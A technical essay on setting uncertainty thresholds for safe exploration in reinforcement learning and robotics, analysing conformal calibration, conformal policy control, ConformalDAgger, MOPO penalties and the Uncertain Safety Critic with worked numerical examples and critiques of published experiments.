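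The gate also reopens without evidence that the danger has passed. While the margin is infinite, every step counts as error-free by definition, so the working rate rises by the same amount each time. In the example, the gate therefore reopens a fixed number of steps after the six early errors, even if the agent has learned nothing.

One option is to start cautiously. Setting α(1) to 0 instead of 0.05 lowers the maximum number of errors in the first 20 steps from six to one. Cao and Bansal start with the calibrated maximum radius, which covers most errors on familiar trajectories but still lets the robot work. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, apply no conformal margin in the first 100 steps of each episode, while the program collects scores under the new conditions. At a declared rate of 2%, the program needs at least 49 scores before the margin is finite, but a robot on unfamiliar ground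 would be safer with a wide provisional margin during that time.

The second part of the objection is that the program has to observe errors to learn from them. If an error means an accident, the threshold improves only through accidents. If the gate blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have caused an accident (see the next section). SafeOpt avoids this problem because it measures every input it tries, but it still learns from unsafe trials.

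Designers can count something less harmful than an accident as an error. If a connector breaks at 40 newtons, the program can count any force above 30 as an error and tighten the gate before the connector breaks. Prediction errors are even more useful, since the program can measure them at every step without the robot coming near an accident. Huriot and colleagues argue that early violations of the learned safety value make their filter more cautious, and that the robot can often still recover from them.

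This works only if the substitute error rises before the harm occurs. Huriot and colleagues state that errors in their learned value "can be assumed to correlate" with changes in actual safety, but in the slippery zone their score stayed at zero while the car headed for an obstacle. The observed prediction error did rise in time. However, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge, it responds only after a change has begun, so it cannot help if the first step in the new conditions is fatal.

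A designer can also cap the working rate at the declared rate, so that long quiet periods don't loosen the gate. In the example, this reduces the longest possible run of errors from 58 to six. The upper limit on errors still holds, and only the lower side of the bound is lost, so the gate may cause more interruptions than the declared rate requires when conditions are easy.

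## Whether calibration survives when the agent changes its own data

An exploring agent causes much of the change in its data that can make a calibrated threshold unreliable. It keeps changing which actions it takes, and its gate determines which outcomes anyone observes. Supporters of calibration argue that a program can calculate the effect of a new policy in advance, because the policy's rule for choosing actions is known.

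### Reweighting old data for a new policy

Suppose a safe policy for the USB arm pushes gently on 98% of steps and hard on 2%. In 1,000 recorded steps, the 980 gentle pushes caused 10 violations and the 20 hard ones caused 6, an overall rate of 1.6%. A new policy pushes hard on 10% of steps. Reweighting the recorded steps gives an estimate of its violation rate before it runs. Each hard push counts 0.10/0.02 = 5 times and each gentle push 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.918 times, which gives 6 × 5 + 10 × 0.918 ≈ 39 violations per 1,000 steps, or 3.9%.

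The same shift can make an uncertainty threshold miscalibrated. If τ flags 5% of safe actions and the new policy takes the flagged actions five times as often, the false-alarm rate rises to 25%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for such shifts by weighting each calibration score by the likelihood ratio, which is the input's new probability divided by its old one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that this works if the same input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes.

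*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that reweighting shrinks the effective sample size and makes the realised error rate more variable. A common estimate of the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, the 1,000 recorded steps have an effective sample size of about 750. If the new policy always pushed hard, it would be only 20, because the gentle pushes would have a weight of zero.

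The 2019 method assumes that the new distribution is fixed in advance. But a learning agent chooses its next actions based on the data it has already collected, so the new distribution depends on that data. This is called feedback covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extended the guarantee to one round of feedback, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extended it to many rounds. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows why the likelihood ratio can still be computed. The probability of a recorded case is the probability of choosing the action times the probability of the outcome given that action. The second factor is unknown, but it is the same under both policies, so it cancels from the ratio.

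These methods evaluate a policy chosen in advance. Using the estimates to choose the policy creates a new bias. Suppose ten candidate policies all have a true risk of 12%, the limit is 10%, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Each candidate has a 16% chance of looking safe, but there is an 82% chance that at least one does.

### Conformal policy control

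To avoid this bias, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. They don't use an uncertainty score. Their threshold is a cap b on the likelihood ratio between the new policy and a safe one (they write it as β). The capped policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

> min(new probability, b × safe probability)

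A very low cap reproduces the safe policy, and a very high one reproduces the new policy. For each cap, the program reweights the recorded losses and adds one imaginary case with the largest possible loss, B, and the largest possible weight. The table applies this to the USB example.

| Cap b | Share of hard pushes | Estimated violation rate | Rate with the imaginary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
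| 2 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% |

The program searches from the most cautious cap upwards and stops at the first one that exceeds the declared rate α, even if a higher cap happens to look safe. With α = 3%, it chooses b = 2.

Rejection sampling then applies the cap. The new policy proposes an action, and the program accepts it with probability b times the safe policy's probability of that action divided by the new policy's. If this value is above 1, the program always accepts. With b = 2, the arm carries out every proposed gentle push and 40% of the proposed hard ones. After a rejection, the program draws another proposal. When b is small, drawing proposals from the safe policy and accepting those the new policy also favours is more efficient. Neither version requires retraining, so the same two policies can serve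 users with different declared rates.

The theorem limits the expected loss to

> α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 3% and B = 1, the limit is 4.0% if ε is 0.01 and 7.9% if ε is 0.05. The declared rate is therefore close to a real limit only if no single case has much influence on the cap.

The theorem also requires exact weights, which involve every possible order of the calibration cases. Twenty cases can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so the program treats all past actions as draws from one mixture of the earlier policies. It also estimates the largest weight from a sample of proposals. The evidence that these approximations preserve the declared rate is experimental.

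### Losses that don't fall steadily with caution

Prinster and colleagues extend conformal risk control to losses that can increase with caution, using the same search from cautious to aggressive settings. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of the setting, and swapping one calibration case moves the chosen setting by ε on average, the expected loss is at most α + Kε.

The search order alone isn't enough. Their counterexample has three equally likely cases and four settings. With α = 0.2 and B = 0.3, the losses are:

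| Setting | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Safest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If case 1 is new, the program calibrates on cases 2 and 3 and chooses the most aggressive setting, where case 1 has a loss of 0.30. If case 2 is new, it chooses the second setting, and if case 3 is new, the third. The new case's loss is therefore always 0.30, which exceeds the declared limit of 0.20.

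For an unknown machine, nobody can check how abruptly the loss changes with the setting. In policy control, only the agent's own action probabilities have to change smoothly, and the cap ensures this because doubling b can at most double or halve the probability of any action.

Prinster and colleagues tested the extension on about 5,000 medical questions from a 2024 dataset. The answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, by then an old model. GPT-4o had split each answer into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked them against a reference answer. The program drops claims whose confidence score is below a threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. A stricter threshold can increase this loss. For example, if it removes two true claims from an answer with three true claims and one false claim, the false share rises from 25% to 50%.

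The researchers tested 20 declared rates from 0.5% to 10% on 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims stayed at or below the declared rate throughout, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives. Because the splits were random, the test questions resembled the calibration questions. The experiment therefore supports the extension to new kinds of loss but does not test the case where an agent changes its own data.

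### Tests in which the agent does change its data

In Prinster and colleagues' active-learning experiments, a program chooses which records to learn from. They used datasets on a robot arm (8,192 records), aircraft wings (1,503) and healthcare use (33,005). The uncapped policy is a form of pure exploration, about 22,000 times as likely to choose the most uncertain record as the least uncertain one.

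The safety constraint is artificial and usually classes records as feasible if they follow the main pattern in the data and infeasible if they don't. At a declared rate of 20%, the capped policy kept violations at the target on all three datasets while its prediction error fell. In some cases it predicted better than the uncapped policy.

Each of these short runs started with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration, and added ten more. With ten equally weighted calibration records, one violation gives an adjusted rate of 2/11, or 18%, and two give 27%. The program could therefore confirm even the safe policy only if at most one of the ten was infeasible. Infeasible records also still returned labels, though noisier ones, so mistakes never caused missing outcomes.

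The experiment on biomolecular design used artificial test functions instead of real molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a sequence was infeasible if it contained a forbidden pair of adjacent symbols. The safe policy learned from pairs of sequences in which one improved on the other. Later versions of the policy learned from the scores of their own proposals.

The share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80% without a cap but followed the declared rate when a cap was set. The capped policy still found better sequences over time. Declared rates above 60% gave slightly better results than no cap, probably because the program wasted fewer trials. Rates that high are tolerable only where a failure does no more harm than wasting a test.

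A fourth experiment compared the method with a standard optimiser on an artificial problem with two inputs. The optimiser exceeded the declared violation rate of 40% at all three tested values of the setting that controls how randomly it samples. The capped version stayed well below that rate and found solutions about as good or better. This supports the claim that a declared rate can replace some hand tuning.

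### What the guarantee assumes about the agent and its surroundings

The starting policy's true violation rate must be at most α. Prinster and colleagues argue that any baseline whose risk the user accepts can serve as the starting policy, but measuring that risk is harder than accepting it. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails on at most 1% of attempts, a designer needs about 300 attempts without a failure.

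The safe policy must also give some probability to every action the new policy might take. If it gives an action zero probability, the cap of b times that probability is also zero, and the capped policy can never try the action. Rotman and colleagues' buffer rule for video streaming always makes the same choice in the same situation, so a capped policy built on it couldn't explore at all. A designer would first have to add some randomness to the rule, which would lead the program to choose some untested actions.

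The program needs the probability of each action under both policies. Many policy networks output these probabilities directly. Otherwise the program has to estimate their ratio, and the researchers warn that errors in the estimate void conformal guarantees.

The loss must have an upper limit, and a high limit requires a lot of data. If the worst accident's loss is a thousand times the declared average loss, the program needs at least 999 equally weighted calibration cases, the same minimum as for a declared error rate of 0.1%. Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average.

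For a robot, the hardest assumption to meet is that the distribution of situations stays the same. A medical question doesn't depend on the previous answer, but a robot arm's next position depends on its last movement, so a new policy changes which states the arm enters as well as what it does in them. Reweighting single actions doesn't correct for the change in states.

A designer could treat a whole attempt as one action. The unknown dynamics would then cancel out of the likelihood ratio, leaving the product of the action ratios at every step. But if the new policy is only 5% more likely to take each of 120 actions, that product is about 350. Keeping it to 2 would require an average ratio of no more than 1.006 per step. The method would then either allow very little change to the policy or depend on a few heavily weighted attempts. None of the four experiments involves a long control task,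 so they don't show that the method can make a robot's exploration safe.

### When the gate hides the outcome

Recalibration can make a gate stricter each time, because nobody learns whether a blocked action would have been safe. Suppose a program recalibrates τ after every session for a 5% false-alarm rate, using only the safe actions the gate let through. Each new threshold blocks another 5% of the safe actions the last one allowed. After ten calibrations, the true false-alarm rate is about 40% instead of the intended 5%.

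Weighting can't correct this, because the gate gives the blocked actions a probability of zero. If the gate instead let through a random tenth of them, each observed outcome could be counted ten times. Conformal policy control similarly carries out the proposed hard pushes in the example with a known probability of 40%. The drawback is that the agent deliberately takes some actions it has reason to avoid.

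Asking an expert provides information without that risk. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, present ConformalDAgger, in which a robot draws a margin q around its predicted action. An error occurs when the expert's action lies outside the margin. If the expert provides an action, which happens with probability p, the program computes

> q(t+1) = q(t) + (η/p) · (err(t) − α)

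Otherwise q stays the same. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a percentile, but this rule adjusts the margin itself, so the margin never becomes infinite. With α = 0.1, η = 0.01 and p = 0.2, an observed error widens the margin by 0.045, and an observed success narrows it by 0.005. These steps are five times as large as they would be if every label arrived, because only a fifth of them do.

For a constant step size, the theorem says that the average error rate differs from α by at most

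> (B + η/p) / (ηT)

where B is the largest possible score and T is the number of steps. With η = 0.6B and p = 0.2, this is 33 percentage points after 20 steps and 6.7 after 100. Zhao and colleagues state the bound as if it held in every run, but their proof averages over when the labels arrive. In about 1% of runs, no label arrives in the first 20 steps. The margin then never moves, and all 20 steps can be errors, although the bound permits an error rate of at most 43%. It is safer to read the result as a statement about the average over many runs.

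In simulation, a robot learned from ten demonstrations to carry a cup to a goal, then practised for 15 rounds while the expert volunteered corrections on 20% of steps. When the expert switched to a different goal, interventions under ConformalDAgger rose from about 20% of steps to 60%, compared with about 30% under Menda and colleagues' EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's error rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. ConformalDAgger's final error rate was still twice the rate of 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues declared in their other tests.

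In a test on a real robot arm, the expert switched from wiping a whiteboard in a straight line to wiping it in a zigzag. With ConformalDAgger, the robot queried the expert more often and then learned a clearer zigzag than it did with the other methods.

ConformalDAgger's main advantage over EnsembleDAgger appeared when the expert's behaviour changed. The two performed about equally well when the researchers instead moved the robot's starting position, which took it into unfamiliar states. Exploration also takes an agent into unfamiliar states, so these results give little reason to expect ConformalDAgger to offer better protection during exploration. Also, a robot's action isn't necessarily dangerous just because the expert would have acted differently.

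ConformalDAgger calibrates the uncertainty score but leaves the threshold, τ, to be set by hand. The robot asks for help when the size of its margin exceeds τ, which was 0.06 in simulation and 0.07 on the real arm. In simulation, a τ of 0.03 made it ask on 70% to 80% of steps even before the expert changed. Error rates were fairly stable for values from 0.03 to 0.15, but at 0.18 and above the robot might not ask for help when it needed it. The range of stable values is wide enough to make hand tuning easier, and it also helps that the margin is in the units of the robot's actions.

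### A test that could settle the dispute

The decisive test would compare declared violation rates with realised ones over whole training runs, counting violations from the first action. Researchers would declare several rates, such as 1%, 5% and 20%, and keep every other setting fixed across environments with different reward scales, dynamics and episode lengths. They would test a threshold calibrated once, a threshold that adapts during the run, and a policy with a capped likelihood ratio.

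In a simulator, researchers can also find out what blocked actions would have done. Whenever the gate blocks an action, they can copy the simulated state, take the action in the copy and record the result. The agent must not learn from these copies, because the test is meant to measure the effect of not having that data. If the true violation rate is 5%, estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 independent attempts. Steps from the same training run are not independent, so the test needs many separate runs as well as many steps.

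If the violation rate under a threshold calibrated once stays near the declared rate throughout training, the feedback loop matters less in practice than in theory. If violations climb under that threshold but not under the adaptive or capped methods, those methods are worth their added complexity. The researchers would also have to report how often the fallback acted and how much the agent learned, since a gate that always uses a safe fallback can meet any declared violation rate.

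## Whether a better threshold can make up for a poor uncertainty score

Hand tuning, percentiles and conformal calibration are all ways to choose where to split a list of states ranked by uncertainty score. A better method can find a better split, but if dangerous states are scattered through the list, any split will either miss some of them or block many safe states.

### Two rankings of the same ten states

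Suppose an agent meets ten states, seven safe (S) and three dangerous (D). Two uncertainty scores rank them from lowest to highest:

> Score A: S S S S S S D S D D
>
> Score B: S D S S S D S S D S

Lowering the threshold stops more states, starting from the right.

| States stopped | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 miss, 0 false alarms | 2 misses, 1 false alarm |
| 4 | 0 misses, 1 false alarm | 2 misses, 3 false alarms |
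| 5 | 0 misses, 2 false alarms | 1 miss, 3 false alarms |
| 9 | 0 misses, 6 false alarms | 0 misses, 6 false alarms |

To catch every dangerous state, the gate has to block one of the seven safe states with score A and six with score B. Score A ranks the dangerous state higher in 20 of the 21 pairs of a dangerous and a safe state, while score B does so in 11, which is little better than chance. A conformal threshold can still keep the miss rate within a low declared limit with score B, but only by stopping the agent almost everywhere.

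A threshold that varies by state can do more than a fixed one. Suppose the two states with the lowest B scores come from free movement and the other eight from inserting a connector. A separate threshold for each phase can then catch all three dangerous states with three false alarms instead of six. This is equivalent to subtracting each phase's threshold from its scores, which produces a new ranking. The improvement comes from knowing which phase each state belongs to.

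Research on classifiers that can decline to answer makes the same distinction. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates the ranking error from the other reasons such a classifier falls short of an ideal one. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order leaves the ranking error unchanged. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists changes that can reduce the ranking error, including ensembles and extra network outputs that use the features of each input.

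### How well ensemble scores rank prediction errors

Lu and colleagues measured this ranking directly in work released in 2021 and published in 2022. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, they compared each ensemble's uncertainty scores with the squared error of its next-state predictions. One test used states recorded from other policies. In a harder test, they trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty for uncertainty, picked those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their steps in the real simulator to find the errors.

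The table shows rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the states by score gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Score | HalfCheetah, recorded | HalfCheetah, model-generated | Hopper, recorded | Hopper, model-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
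| Largest noise predicted by any member | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

If the ranks behave like those of two jointly normal quantities, a score with a correlation of 0.79 orders about 80% of random pairs correctly, compared with about 72% for a correlation of 0.61 and 51% for 0.04. On HalfCheetah, no threshold could turn either of the last two scores into a useful gate. The first three are much closer together, so choosing among them matters less.

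The drop from 0.82 to 0.61 on HalfCheetah is a concern for exploration because a policy that maximises predicted reward tends to lead the agent to states where the prediction is too high, and the scores ranked errors less well in those states. Adding models to the ensemble did not reliably help, since the number of models that ranked errors best depended on the robot, the data and the score.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the scores detect the largest errors. The ensemble's standard deviation had a 0.90 chance of ranking a random error from the worst 10% above a random smaller error, and a 0.93 chance for the worst 1%. However, its average precision, the share of alarms that are correct averaged over different detection rates, fell from 0.55 for the worst 10% to 0.25 for the worst 1%. Severe errors are rare, so even a score that ranks them well produces mostly false alarms.

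The scores were worse at detecting distance from the training data. Some states far from the data received low uncertainty, and in some of these the model's predictions were accurate, so a gate that let the agent act there would be relying on good predictions. But Lu and colleagues point out that neural networks can give distant inputs nearly the same internal representation as familiar ones, in which case the low uncertainty may be unjustified. They also found wrong predictions close to the training data. An accurate prediction of the next state doesn't make that state safe, so these correlations with model error don't directly show how well the scores predict accidents.

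### Recalibrating the model

A designer can also correct the model's probabilities before the gate uses them. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) adds one step to the usual training loop. After each trial, the program sets aside part of the data, trains the model on the rest, and uses the held-out part to learn a correction R.

For each case set aside, the program records the percentile of the predicted distribution at which the true outcome fell. Suppose only 85% of outcomes fall below the predicted 95th percentile. Then R(0.95) = 0.85, and the corrected 95th percentile is higher than the predicted one. If the lower tail is off by the same amount, the model's 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes. With normally distributed errors, the correction widens these intervals from ±1.64σ to ±2.61σ.

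The correction widens the interval from ±0.16 to ±0.26 cm for a state with σ = 0.1 cm, and from ±0.49 to ±0.78 cm for a state with σ = 0.3 cm. If the robot has 0.2 cm of clearance, a gate that requires the whole interval to fit would allow the first movement before the correction and block it afterwards. Both intervals grow by the same factor, so the states keep their order. On robots, Malik and colleagues correct each state variable separately, so the order may change somewhat if the score combines several variables.

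The correction improved decisions that depend on the size of the uncertainty:

- In a stock-keeping task for perishable goods, waste and unmet demand fell from 20,506 to 16,793 units. The researchers report an improvement of 14%, but these totals imply 18%.
- On HalfCheetah, the agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed.
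- In a task of repeatedly choosing the option with the highest upper confidence bound, reward rose on all four real datasets, for example from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200 on census data. It did not change noticeably on two artificial datasets, where the model's assumptions held or its intervals needed little correction.

These programs weigh uncertainty against reward, so they benefit when the amount of uncertainty is estimated accurately. Malik and colleagues concede that uncalibrated forecasts may still work if they rank the agent's actions correctly. They also warn that a robot relying on a miscalibrated 90% interval is more likely to enter a failure state, but their experiments measured reward, not safety violations.

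The correction is also reliable only for states like those in the calibration data. Suppose the robot enters a region where its true errors have a standard deviation of 5σ. The corrected interval of ±2.61σ is still labelled a 90% interval, but it contains only about 40% of outcomes. Recalibrating after every trial helps only once the robot has visited the region.

### Replacing the cut-off with a penalty

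Some algorithms avoid a cut-off altogether by making uncertain actions less attractive. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train an agent on recorded data inside a learned simulator, where it maximises

> r − λu

instead of the reward r. Here u is the uncertainty score and λ is a weight. Unlike Kidambi and colleagues' threshold, a penalty doesn't end the simulated attempt, so the agent can take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. Lu and colleagues found that model errors often come in short spikes from which a simulated attempt can recover, which supports this argument. In a simulator, an uncertain step cannot break anything, so the benefit may not carry over to a real machine.

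The weight λ converts uncertainty into reward, so it has the same scale problem as a threshold on value estimates. Suppose action A has a reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while action B has a reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.6. With λ = 5, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0, so the agent chooses A. If the rewards are ten times larger but the uncertainties stay the same, A is worth 9.5 and B is worth 27, so the agent chooses B. Raising λ to 50 would restore the original choice. An uncertainty threshold of 0.3 would block B in both cases.

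A penalty may also fail to stop an unfamiliar action if the agent overestimates its reward.

Theory gives a value for λ. If no reward exceeds r_max in size and u is a valid upper bound on the model's error, Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return is never higher than the true return when

> λ = γ · r_max / (1 − γ)

Like the weight in Wendl and colleagues' theorem, this λ adjusts for scale and for the discount factor. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 99, so an uncertainty of just over 0.01 would cancel the largest possible reward. In the experiments, the researchers choose λ by hand instead of using the formula, because u is the largest noise predicted by any member of the ensemble, which is not a proven bound.

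On 11 of 12 datasets, MOPO scored higher than the same kind of algorithm without the penalty. The exception was a Hopper dataset that includes expert behaviour, where MOPO scored 23.7 and the algorithm without the penalty scored 56.0.

A penalty is also more sensitive than a gate to the form of the score. Squaring u in the example changes the uncertainties to 0.01 and 0.36. With λ = 5, B is then worth more than A (1.2 against 0.95). A gate's decisions stay the same if the designer squares the threshold too. Lu and colleagues saw large effects of this kind. On Hopper, ensemble standard deviation performed well as a penalty but variance never did, while on HalfCheetah variance brought large gains.

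### One setting for twelve datasets

Lu and colleagues also provide the best evidence here against tuning every task separately. They used one setting on all twelve datasets: ten models, the ensemble's standard deviation as the score, simulated attempts of 20 steps, and a target of 1 for the average penalty. Their average result was 49.0, which is 43% higher than the 34.2 for MOPO, whose settings came from a search on each environment.

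However, the program adjusts the weight λ during training, starting from λ = 1, so that the average of λu approaches the target. (As printed, the update rule would push this average away from the target, so its sign is probably reversed.) If a different ensemble makes all uncertainty scores ten times larger, λ becomes ten times smaller and the penalty stays the same. But the target is in units of reward, so it still depends on the reward scale.

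The single setting also changed the uncertainty score and the length of the simulated attempts, so the gain does not come from better tuning alone. Tuning for each dataset with the automatic search still raised the average to 65.2, a third higher than with the single setting.

For three datasets, the search kept MOPO's original score. On one of these, the Hopper dataset with expert behaviour, the result rose from 24.9 in Lu and colleagues' own run of MOPO to 105.8. The search raised λ to 39, lengthened the simulated attempts to 43 steps and used twelve models instead of seven. Poor settings can therefore lose most of the performance possible with a given score. When two scores rank cases about equally well, as the two common ones in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* probably did, the setting matters more than the choice of score.

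### The Uncertain Safety Critic

A more recent method uses uncertainty to correct the agent's estimate of harm. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, start from a safety critic, a network that predicts the total future cost of an action. Earlier "conservative" critics raise these predictions almost everywhere, which blurs the difference between dangerous actions and merely unfamiliar ones. The Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates the increase where the prediction is uncertain, using the weight

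> log(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above average, otherwise 1)

The uncertainty u measures how strongly the critic's parameters respond to one sample compared with the others in the same batch. As printed, the formula always gives a value between 0 and 1, so the weight is at most 1.39. Because u is a ratio, changing the units of cost has little effect on it. The program also normalises the critic's outputs before applying the weight.

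A further step is meant to improve the predictions. For the most uncertain samples, the program estimates a cost from nearby samples with confident predictions and trains the critic on that estimate. Removing this step raised average costs on all six test tasks. The step relies on cost changing smoothly between neighbouring states, so a narrow hazard between two safe states could receive a low estimate.

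The table shows the average cost per episode during training, over five runs.

| Task | Budget | No safety method | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.36 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 9.50 | 5.57 | 6.02 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 10.30 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 8.19 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

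Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations. Their example is CarButton1, where the cost is 37% lower than with no safety method but higher than with the conservative critic. The new method exceeded its budget on four of the six tasks, though only slightly on CarGoal2. It also earned the highest reward of all eight methods on four tasks, so it does offer a better balance between reward and cost. In ten test runs after training, its cost on CarGoal2 averaged 20.3, about four times the budget, and varied widely between runs.

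The researchers also report that, on CarGoal2, the error in how predicted cost changes from place to place was 83% lower than an ordinary safety critic's. The critic's errors fell as they limited the test to its most confident predictions, which suggests that the uncertainty score ranks errors usefully.

Designers still have to choose several numbers. The policy maximises reward minus λ times predicted cost, and the program raises λ whenever the cost of an episode exceeds the budget. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose λ, but does have to set a budget for each task. The researchers also tuned the underlying learning algorithm by hand for individual environments.

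The method also keeps its cut-off fixed at 0.3 in every task, although the cost of a violation differs between tasks. If an action's predicted cost is above the cut-off, the program generates random variations of the action and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. In the car tasks, touching a hazard costs 0.2, so a single predicted contact never triggers the cut-off. In HalfCheetah, each step above the speed limit costs 1, so with a discount factor of 0.95, a single certain violation triggers it up to 23 steps in advance. Dividing the predicted cost by the cost of one violation before comparing it with 0.3 would remove this difference.
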